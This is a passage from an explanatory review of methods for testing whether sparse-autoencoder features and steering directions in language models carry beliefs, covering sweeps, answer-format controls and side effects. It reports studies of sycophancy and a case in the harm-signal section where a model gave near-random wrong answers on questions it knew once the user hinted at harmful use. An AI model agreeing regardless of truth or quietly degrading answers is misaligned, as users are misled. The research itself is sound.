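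Survey researchers have known about acquiescence in people for decades. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses models' responses to more than 37,975 question variations, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the bias in humans. It also warns against rewording questions in the "don't you agree" form used in an earlier study of models, because "yes" to a negative question may mean either agreement or disagreement. For the same reason, a plain opposite ("Is ibuprofen dangerous?") is often a better test than a negation ("Is it false that ibuprofen is safe?").

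The closest published case is *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), which tested a steering direction rather than an SAE feature in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The direction was the average activation before the model disagreed with a user minus the average before it agreed. Buchan added it to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. On each of 25 topics, the user stated an opinion in some conversations and its opposite in others. Without steering, the model usually agreed that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but rejected the opposite about as often, so testing only the first opinion would have made this look just as sycophantic.

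On the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%, from 93%. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from 96%. So the direction carried more than sycophancy. But it was not a uniform push towards "no", which should have affected both groups about equally. When the average rates are converted to log-odds, the first drop is still about three times as large as the second, so the ceiling on agreement rates does not explain the difference. A researcher who had tested only false statements would have missed the drop on true ones, because the model agreed with statements like "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time before steering.

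Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) got a cleaner separation in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had a user make a claim about the answer, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They found one direction for agreeing with wrong claims and another for agreeing with right ones. The cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct but had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. From about layer 20, steering along one direction changed that kind of agreement and had little effect on the other.

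The two results are probably compatible. Buchan steered at layer 8, where Vennemeyer and colleagues would expect a general signal for agreement, and computed the direction from both kinds of agreement together. Depth may not fully explain the difference, though, since Llama already partly separated the two kinds at layer 8. When clamping an early-layer feature flips a claim, there is extra reason to suspect that the feature represents agreement in general.

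The control question should also resemble the target question as closely as possible, because unrelated questions may not reveal a bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, steered two large models towards various concepts and asked whether they detected an injected thought. They found little bias when they used blunt, unrelated control questions whose answer is clearly no. They then kept the experiment's framing and changed only the question. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real question at that layer, so some of the effect remained after accounting for this bias.

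### Changing the answer format

A clamp might also make the model favour the word "yes", the letter A or whichever option comes first, without making it any more agreeable. To check, the researcher can ask the same question with "A. True, B. False" and then with the options reversed. If the clamped model picks A both times, the clamp is affecting its choice of letter or position rather than the content of its answer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that biases towards particular tokens and positions often explain why steering works on some examples and fails on others. These biases are separate from those of the unsteered model, so measuring that model does not reveal them. Simple changes to the researchers' data preparation did not remove them.

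*Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to answer a question from a passage, or write "Unknown" if the passage did not contain the answer. The researchers found features that, when amplified, made the model write "Unknown" in more than 90% of cases where it would otherwise have answered. These features might represent the model's belief that it lacks the information, or they might just promote the word "Unknown". The researchers then changed the instructions so that the model had to write "NULL" instead. Features from layer 19 and below generally kept working, but the success rate of later ones fell to about 0% because they had been promoting the word "Unknown".

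Free-form questions remove the answer options. When asked what a friend should know before taking ibuprofen, a model that represents the drug as unsafe can express this in many ways, whereas a feature that only promotes "No" or "B" has little effect on the answer. The drawback is that someone must judge whether the answer makes the claim being tested. A hasty judge may mistake a text full of "risk", "bleeding" and "consult your doctor" for a claim that ibuprofen is dangerous, even if the text concludes that the drug is fine for most people.

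Paraphrase and translation test whether the effect depends on particular words. If the clamp makes the chatbot reject "Is ibuprofen safe?" but not "Could I take an Advil for this?", the effect may depend on the word "safe". A result that survives translation into Korean is less likely to be due to English vocabulary. It could still be due to topic, since a topic feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge can be active in many languages.

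### Features that detect and features that promote

Researchers can also study whether a feature mainly detects patterns in the text or mainly pushes the model towards certain words. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

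For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability q, they compute

(1 − r/V) × q

and subtract the same quantity without the amplification. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes a listed word almost certain to come next.

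Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, most features scored low on both. Very few features in any layer scored high on both.

A layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the word it had just read were "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair. When the researchers kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed words in a short continuation rose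 from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

This selection is useful for steering, but it makes it harder to tell what the model believes. Picking the features that control the output best favours those that promote particular words, so a researcher looking for a dramatic flip may end up with a feature for the word "unsafe". The "primary" example suggests that clamping an input feature can also make the model continue as if the prompt had contained something it did not. Clamping a feature that detects warnings about ibuprofen might therefore have the same effect as adding a forum post with such a warning to the prompt. And a feature that does represent the drug as unsafe could easily score low on both measures, because both count only individual tokens.

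Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find a similar pattern from the weights alone. They compare the SAE's encoder with the model's input vocabulary and its decoder with the output vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features recognise a coherent group of input words, but few do after the first third of the model. The share of features that predict a coherent group of output words rises from near zero in the early layers to over half in the last one. They tested the output finding by ablating features in Llama and in a Gemma model. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a feature tied to a group of words changed the score of its top word more than removing a similar-sized feature without such a group.

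They also point out that a feature can affect the model without promoting any word, by changing which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on. Neither a list of the words that activate the feature nor a list of the words it promotes would show this effect, which matters in both of the real cases at the end of this section.

### Planting cue words in unrelated text

One way to test whether a feature labelled "ibuprofen is dangerous" responds to vocabulary is to insert the words that most activate it, perhaps "contraindicated" and "seek medical advice", into a pancake recipe. The feature should still activate if it responds to vocabulary, but stay inactive if it carries information about the drug.

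*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applied this test to features that supposedly carry reasoning. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words and short phrases that most activated each feature into 64-token pieces of web text. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features had a d of at least 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, 66 of the 100 features had a d of at least 0.8, which counts as a large effect.

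For 248 of the features that did not respond to planted words, the researchers tried to refute the claim that the feature detects reasoning. They used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detects from its top words and passages. Gemini then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer fitted the guess. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted against it if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind, and none of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

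The planted words are strong evidence, because a feature for reasoning should not respond to "wait" in an unrelated web page. The second stage is less decisive, because a capable model searching for exceptions might find some for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with undisputed meanings, such as one for French text, would show how often they pass. The researchers also acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, in which case no single feature could pass.

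Inserting words into a text only tests what activates a feature, so the researchers also amplified three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Changes like these would not show that the label is correct, since a clamp that just damages the model's answers could cause them too.

### Whether a feature does the same thing everywhere

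In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in the middle of Gemma-2-2B have the same effect wherever they are active, as one might expect of a feature that carries a definite piece of information. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the vector of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. They measured consistency by the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors. It is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts have nothing in common.

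The researchers compared two groups of features. The "value-like" ones help the model recall which country a city is in. The "pointer-like" ones are active when it copies a word, looks one up or applies a rule from the prompt, whatever the words are. Of 239 pointer-like features, only three had effects in a single consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns tested for. A single consistent direction was also rare among value-like features, found in 25 of the more than 10,000 that had enough data. But between 14% and 36% of them, depending on the type of SAE, showed some simpler structure, usually effects confined to a few directions.

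These features still affected the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words and the model had to output the right label. Removing nine pointer-like features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

Inconsistent effects should not count as evidence against belief. The Kobe Bryant feature, for example, contributed to "Sacramento" on one question and to "Boston" on another. The researchers make a similar point about copying, where the right word changes with the prompt. A feature that always promotes the same few words looks more like vocabulary. To test for a consistent claim, a researcher could ask about ibuprofen in twenty ways that call for different words and check whether the clamp moves every answer towards the same view of the drug. The study tested only one model at one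 layer, and its categories describe the contexts it sampled, so the exact proportions may not carry over.

### Wrong answers when the user signals harm

A feature can reverse hundreds of a model's claims without carrying information about any of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions the researchers had written. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

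One possible explanation is that the threatening sentence changed what the model took to be true. The researchers tested this with a feature that is normally active on the correct option. After the threatening sentence, the feature was less active overall, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. This is decent evidence that the model still represented the right answer, particularly because the model went on to choose the wrong option. If the feature had merely tracked the upcoming choice, it would have been more active on the wrong option.

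The errors arose in attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and mostly copies information from the tokens that match best. Some heads normally match a query for "an answer is needed" with a key for "correct answer", and so copy the right letter. After a harmful sentence, the query also contained a feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect". This feature reduced attention to tokens carrying signs of harm, which left the right and wrong options with similar attention scores. Suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%.

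The feature in that last result affects whether the model gives the answer, which is the fourth explanation in the list above. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, and elsewhere it is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. A researcher who saw only that it moves accuracy from 48% to 93% on questions about many different subjects might mistake it for a feature for knowledge. Researchers can recognise this kind of feature by asking about many unrelated claims, because a feature that carries information about one chemical should not also correct answers about locks and passwords.

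The accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, whereas a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score close to zero. The behaviour is therefore closer to guessing than to systematic lying, even though its effect is to withhold information. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably fix the answers, while amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the detection of harm may be spread over more features and layers than refusal is.

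### Following a document or memory

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, and these documents may conflict with what the model learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B can answer from its training that the East India Company used Saint Helena as an important port, but it may name the Royal Mail Ship instead if the prompt includes a retrieved passage about that ship. The model's claim can therefore change without the model losing what it learned in training.

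Xin and colleagues looked for features that control whether the model answers from the document or from memory. They ran 500 examples of each kind of answer and scored each feature by how much more often it was active in one group than in the other. They then amplified one high-scoring feature at a time on 300 new questions. Many of these features switched the model from memory to the document nearly 100% of the time, and random features did much worse. The same features worked about as well in the version of the model trained to follow instructions.

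The effect again worked through attention. Amplifying these features made the heads that copy from the prompt attend more to the document, while amplifying four random features made no significant difference. One weakness of the measurement is that a model could have succeeded by copying an irrelevant phrase, because an answer counted as following the document if enough of its words appeared there.

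Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, edited a small set of features together. All their prompts contained a document that contradicted the model's memory, and they compared cases where the model followed the document with cases where it did not. Without editing, Llama3-8B gave the remembered answer on only about 27% of questions in one dataset. The researchers then removed some of the activity associated with following the document and added some associated with using memory, both only at the last token of the prompt. Edits of this kind steered the model towards either source more accurately than the other methods they tried, including ones that edited whole activations.

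In both studies, the same features changed answers about different subjects, so they can't have encoded the answers themselves. They changed which of two available answers the model gave. If a clamp makes a chatbot call ibuprofen unsafe while an alarming forum post is in the prompt, the researcher should therefore delete the post, and then replace it with one that calls the drug harmless. If the chatbot's claim changes with the post each time, the feature controls how much the model relies on the prompt. If the chatbot still calls ibuprofen unsafe with no post to copy from, a change in which source the model relies on is no longer a plausible explanation.

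## How the claim changes as the intervention gets stronger

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with a clamp on and with it off. Researchers can also vary the clamp's strength, ask the same questions at each setting, and plot how often the model makes the claim. In this plot, called a dose-response curve, the claim often becomes steadily more common as the clamp gets stronger. A smooth curve is weak evidence about what the feature represents, which is still an open question. In medicine, such a pattern helps show that a drug causes an effect, but here the researcher set the feature's value directly, so it is already clear that the clamp caused the change.

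### Running a sweep

A sweep covers a range of strengths, usually both positive and negative, and includes zero as a baseline. Strength can be measured in multiples of the feature's highest natural activation, as in the clamps by Templeton and colleagues, or relative to the length of the residual stream vector. The second unit shows how large the intervention is compared with the rest of the activation.

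The choice matters because the length of the residual vector varies widely between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three small chat models by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction at every token. At the layers they steered, the residual vector had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An added vector of length 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the average length in Llama and less than a hundredth of it in Qwen.

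Scaling by length doesn't make strengths fully comparable across layers, though, so a range that works at one layer may be useless two layers later. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) multiplied its strengths by the residual length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. At layer 24 the output became incoherent, which the paper attributes to the intervention being 2.5 times as large.

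Replies also vary by chance, so researchers need many at each strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked eight questions about the model's identity and collected twelve replies to each. When 84 of the 96 replies contained a certain kind of statement, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 79% to 93%. Replies to the same question tend to resemble each other, and allowing for this widened the interval to 77–97%. For a yes/no question, researchers can avoid sampling by reading the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

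Finally, a sweep needs a measure of coherence at every strength. If the chatbot calls ibuprofen unsafe less often at the highest setting, it may have changed its claim or stopped writing coherent sentences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) swept a direction for truth up to 1.37 times the typical residual length, and the effect weakened at the highest strength. The paper treats this drop as damage rather than as part of the response.

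### Why almost any direction gives a smooth curve

Suppose the chatbot must answer yes or no to "Is ibuprofen unsafe?" Let l be the score (logit) of "yes" minus the score of "no". The probability of "yes" is then

P(yes) = sigmoid(l) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ)

A small push of size s along a direction d changes l by about s(g·d), where g is the gradient of l with respect to the activation. If we write k for g·d and l₀ for the unsteered difference, we get

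P(yes) = sigmoid(l₀ + ks)

With l₀ = −2 and k = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Strength s | Score difference l | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −4 | 2% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 10 | −1 | 27% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 1 | 73% |
| 40 | 2 | 88% |
| 60 | 4 | 98% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 40 moves the probability of "yes" from 12% to 88% along a smooth S-shaped curve. The calculation uses only l₀ and k, so a feature that represents the drug as unsafe, one that promotes the word "yes" and one that makes the model play a nervous lawyer would all produce this curve if they had the same k. Any other direction with a nonzero k would also produce an S-shaped curve, as long as the straight-line approximation holds.

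A sudden flip in the answer is no more informative than a smooth rise. If the software always picks the more likely word, the chatbot's answer changes from "no" at a strength of 19 to "yes" at 21. The underlying score moved by only 0.2, even though the switch looks like a change of mind.

The slope of the effect against intervention strength is more useful than the shape of the curve. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) steered models along a direction fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers, then asked them to judge answers. When the model answered yes or no, one unit of strength shifted the score difference towards the "correct" verdict by 2.39. Random directions of matched size shifted it by less than 0.001. A random direction will therefore usually have a tiny but nonzero slope, and a steep slope shows that the direction affects the answer.

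The curve doesn't show why the answer changes. In the same experiment, the slope was 1.30 when A meant "correct" and B meant "incorrect", but only 0.46 with the letters swapped. Half the sum of these slopes, 0.88, is the push towards the verdict, and half the difference, 0.42, is the push towards the letter A. Either curve alone would have looked like a shift in judgement. At a later layer, the slope with swapped letters was slightly negative, so the push towards a letter outweighed the push towards the verdict.

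The rates can also change little when the scores change a lot. Raising the strength from −1 to 1 moved the yes/no score difference by almost 4.8, which would take a finely balanced question from about 8% to 92%. The overall rate of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points, presumably because the models strongly favored one answer on most questions.

### Reading the curve as a change of belief

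Some researchers do interpret these curves in terms of belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." They varied the strength of a steering direction for a personality, such as a psychopathic one, and the number of earlier answers in the prompt that fitted it. They then modelled the log-odds of a fitting answer as

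am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. On this account, b reflects the model's prior belief in the personality, steering changes that prior, and each example adds evidence.

Across five personality datasets, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. A tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this result, because the answer that matched the personality was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half. The result is good evidence that examples and steering change the same final quantity, and that their effects roughly add up.

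But any two influences that each add to the log-odds would fit this formula. "Belief" here also means something like how strongly the model favours acting as a certain character, not its view about the world. Bigelow and colleagues restrict their claim to moderate strengths because the pattern no longer holds when the intervention is too strong.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It steered Gemma-3-4B with a fixed direction built to favour correct answers, but the direction favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, right or wrong. In the formula above, k had the same sign as l₀. A researcher who tested only questions that the model usually gets right would see it move smoothly towards the truth, even though the direction mostly amplifies existing preferences.

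### Detours and breakdowns

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words. As steering gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, but most individual words first become more likely and then less likely.

This happens because the probabilities of all words sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If word z has the score l_z + k_z·s, its probability rises only while k_z is above the average k of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. As words with large k become more probable, this average rises above the k of one word after another, until only the words with the largest k are still gaining probability.

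This may explain an odd result in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which steered Llama-3.1-8B with a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model wrote "baseball". At a strength of 1 it wrote "soccer", and only at 2 did it write "tennis". Suppose that at strength s the scores are 3 for baseball, 2 + 2s for soccer and −1 + 4s for tennis. Then baseball scores highest at 0, soccer at 1 and tennis at 2, because the feature raises soccer's score somewhat and tennis's score more. The result could also be chance, since the published comparison gives only one reply at each strength.

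Ronge and colleagues had similar problems with a feature for the health effects of coffee. At a strength of 5, it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, but at 6 the model named tea first, and by 8 its grammar was getting worse. A feature labelled as concerning pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths of 2, 5 and 10, and never a pigeon. Features in the middle layers were the easiest to control. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, while steering in late layers often had little effect.

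Context also affected whether features activated. A feature labelled as concerning wine and coffee was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these examples, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

At very high strengths, the prompt stops affecting the output. The model normalises the residual vector before scoring words, so a large enough push outweighs everything else in the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores then depend only on the steering direction. When they pushed models hard towards "lying", the most likely next words included "ridiculous", "thieves" and "truth". If an ibuprofen feature were pushed that far, the model would produce the same words whatever the user had asked.

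Damage begins well before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the damage to the model's prediction of ordinary text grows with the square of the strength when the strength is near zero. Halving a small strength therefore halves the shift in log-odds but cuts the damage to about a quarter. They found the predicted U-shape around zero in all the models they tested, though they used directions from average activations rather than SAE features.

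The range of usable strengths can be very narrow. One attempt to recreate the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that never exceeded 4.77 on natural text. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, however, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. The best overall strength was about half the typical length of the activation vector. Above 20, about four times the feature's maximum on natural text, the model almost always wrote gibberish.

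This makes an average curve hard to interpret, because at any one strength some questions may show no effect while the model can no longer answer others. Checking the model's general ability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ronge and colleagues note that earlier work at Anthropic found little loss of ability at strengths between −5 and 5. They point out that a feature with hardly any effect would pass the same test.

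### A disclaimer that fades in both directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen demonstrate how a full sweep can show that a feature's label is wrong. They asked three models open questions, such as what fascinates them, and looked for features that were more active on the answers than on recipes and car advice. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated it most often began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

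If the label described what the feature does, amplifying it should preserve or increase the disclaimers, and suppressing it should remove them. The researchers swept it on the eight identity questions:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The disclaimers disappeared at both positive and negative strengths. At +500, contemplative language often replaced them. When asked whether it was sentient, the model normally answered that it was not "in the traditional sense", but now it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". A researcher who tried only negative strengths would have seen the disclaimer fade as expected and accepted the feature's label.

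Another feature from the same model, labelled as concerning humans and art, shows how to read such a curve. The researchers asked three open questions and three practical ones, about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, and counted replies containing words such as "consciousness" or "reality". The rate rose from 0% at a strength of −1000 to 50% at zero and 98.6% at +500, then fell slightly to 91.7% at +1000. This is almost the textbook curve, but the feature promoted words about the mind even in answers about soup.

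The other feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", produced an apparent inverted U. The rate was 48.6% at zero and 51.4% at +500, then fell to 1.4% at +1000. But 88.9% of the replies at +1000 were loops or jumbled words, so the rate fell because the output broke down. An inverted U is evidence of a second behaviour only if the text stays coherent as the first becomes less frequent.

By that standard, the contemplative voice in Qwen is only partly convincing. At +500, 12 of the 96 replies had no repeated five-word phrases and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B is a clearer case. At −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was almost as varied as before, and 88.9% of replies were intact.

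Nobody knows how common such switches are. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features, 38 had steady or flat curves and 11 broke down. The last one looked like a switch, but its replies were just repeated words separated by commas. The screen could easily have missed real switches, because the strengths that changed the style of Qwen's text also made the text deteriorate.

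### Features that do damage together

The same study tested three Qwen features, labelled as concerning the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left the soup recipe and the other practical answers intact. Suppressing all three together produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

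To check whether suppressing the three features together had an effect only because it was a larger change, the researchers added 50 random directions, one at a time, at a strength that changed the length and angle of the residual vector by about the same amount. Meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. On the recipe question alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. When one feature was suppressed at about the same overall distortion, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 replies.

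They also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size, and found no such codes in 360 replies. Those sets still did harm, and one of them made more than half the replies fall into loops or similar failures. So suppressing the original three features caused a distinctive kind of damage, not just more of it. The comparison with random directions also gave the same result in Gemma and Llama. But when they matched the size of the intervention in Llama, suppressing one feature did about as much damage as suppressing all three, so the joint effect there came mainly from the intervention's size.

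Suppressing several features together helps uncover redundancy, but it can also mislead. If a chatbot then stops calling ibuprofen unsafe, the reason may be that it can no longer write about anything specific.

However, these experiments are not ablations. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on the open questions than on the practical ones, and no feature in the dictionary differed by more than 32. If decoder directions have a length of about 1, as they usually do, a push of −500 goes far past zero, and even the smallest steps in the disclaimer sweep were many times larger than these differences.

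### Damage that repetition checks miss

Many steering studies check coherence by looking for loops and very short replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a typical version, which flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters or repeats a word six times in a row or a character 21 times. With the disclaimer feature at +500, this check flagged nothing, yet the replies had only 46% of their usual lexical diversity (distinct words divided by total words). With all three features amplified together, practical answers had 35% of their usual diversity and none was intact, but the check again flagged nothing. The model was reusing whole phrases, such as "I ponder on the nature of", without repeating any single word six times in a row.

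Another common check measures how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model. The nonsense was repetitive and so easy to predict, and it scored only 1.3 to 1.7 times the usual level, while the contemplative voice scored 6.8 times. Discarding the highest-scoring replies would have removed the real change of style and kept the nonsense.

A measure of lexical diversity takes little compute and would have caught most of these cases. It isn't sufficient alone, because one set of replies kept 95% of its diversity even though the older check flagged 30.6% of them. The researchers also didn't calibrate their threshold for an intact reply against human ratings. Still, a published curve checked only with a loop detector may include a lot of broken text.

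### What a more telling curve would look like

A sweep is most useful within the feature's natural range. Suppose that in the ibuprofen example the feature never exceeds 6 on real text. With l₀ = −2 and k = 0.1, raising it from 0 to 6 moves "yes" from 12% to only 20%. "Yes" doesn't become more likely than not until the strength passes 20, more than three times the natural maximum. Nearly all of the rise in the curve then comes from states that the model never enters by itself. If k were 0.7, the same increase from 0 to 6 would move "yes" from 12% to 90%, and the feature could plausibly be part of how the model normally decides.

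Researchers can learn more by comparing the curve with what happens when nobody intervenes. They could collect leaflets, trial summaries and forum posts about ibuprofen, and record the feature's activation and the log-odds of "unsafe" after each one. Suppose the log-odds rise from −2 to 2.2 as the natural activation goes from 0 to 6, but clamping the feature from 0 to 6 raises them by only 0.6. The feature accounts for about a seventh of the difference, and the rest comes from other things that change along with it. If the clamp reproduces most of the rise, the feature probably has the same effect in ordinary use as it does under the clamp. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out that the feature represents a role or a choice of source, since these also vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers still need to vary the question as described earlier.

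*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) made this kind of comparison for 270 features of a driving model. It measured how each feature's natural activation correlated with properties of the planned route, and then how amplifying the feature changed those properties. The correlations predicted the direction of the effect best for the car's sideways movement. A similar comparison for a language model's claims would identify features whose effect when clamped has little to do with their ordinary effect.

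A researcher can also change what the answers mean and repeat the sweep. Suppose a chatbot has to write "blue" for safe and "green" for unsafe, and then the other way round. A feature that represents ibuprofen as unsafe should push towards "green" in the first sweep and "blue" in the second. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) changed labels in this way while testing steering directions for tasks, which were much larger than the natural changes in activation. When the prompt assigned new labels to the same answers, the unsteered models followed the new assignment. The steering effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed attached to the original word.

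## Off-target effects and comparison interventions

Clamping a feature usually changes more than the claim a researcher is studying. Suppose a clamp makes a chatbot call ibuprofen unsafe. If the chatbot also starts recommending paracetamol for a sore back, the model may well have changed its view of ibuprofen. But if it also starts making mistakes in long division, the clamp may just have damaged the model. Those mistakes would be an off-target effect, meaning a change that the feature's label gives no reason to expect. To interpret such effects, researchers need to know what causes them and whether a different intervention would have caused them too.

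### Why one feature changes many answers

An SAE has too many decoder directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so some overlap. In the earlier example, a clamp moved the activation by 27 along one feature's direction. If a second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the first, the clamp also moves the activation by 27 × 0.3, or about 8, along the second direction. If the second feature never exceeds 6 on real text, the clamp moves the activation further along that direction than the feature itself ever does.

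According to *Look Before You Steer*, off-target effects are most common for features whose directions have many close neighbours. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, such as refusing a request, the model reaches a given refusal rate at a lower steering strength. A steep dose-response curve may therefore be partly due to features the researcher did not intend to change.

A single dictionary entry can also mix several concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones the SAEs found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all from the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Many of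 the other dictionary entries presumably pointed between several true directions, and clamping one of those entries would push the activations along all of these directions.

Concepts can also be linked in the model's later layers. A model that represents a drug as dangerous should advise against taking it, and may give more cautious answers about similar drugs. Clamping the feature would change those answers even if the SAE had isolated the concept perfectly.

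A large clamp can produce an activation unlike any the model normally produces, and later layers may handle it badly. The resulting disruption can change the model's claim even if the feature is unrelated to that claim.

Off-target effects support a belief reading only when they come from links between concepts. A belief guides what a model infers and does, so if a clamp changed the chatbot's answer to "Is ibuprofen safe?" and nothing else, that would be evidence against a change of belief. Overlap and mixing weaken the belief reading less than disruption does, because the model may still have changed its view, even if a neighbouring feature or another part of the mixture was responsible. If disruption changed the model's claim, there is no reason to think that the model believes the new claim.

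A rough test is whether someone who accepted the new claim would have a reason to change the other answer. Someone who decided ibuprofen was dangerous might reasonably stop recommending naproxen, a related drug, but would have no reason to change their mind about the capital of Australia.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues had judged their clamps mainly by reading the model's replies. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, was the first systematic measurement of side effects. They tested each of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, on every set of questions.

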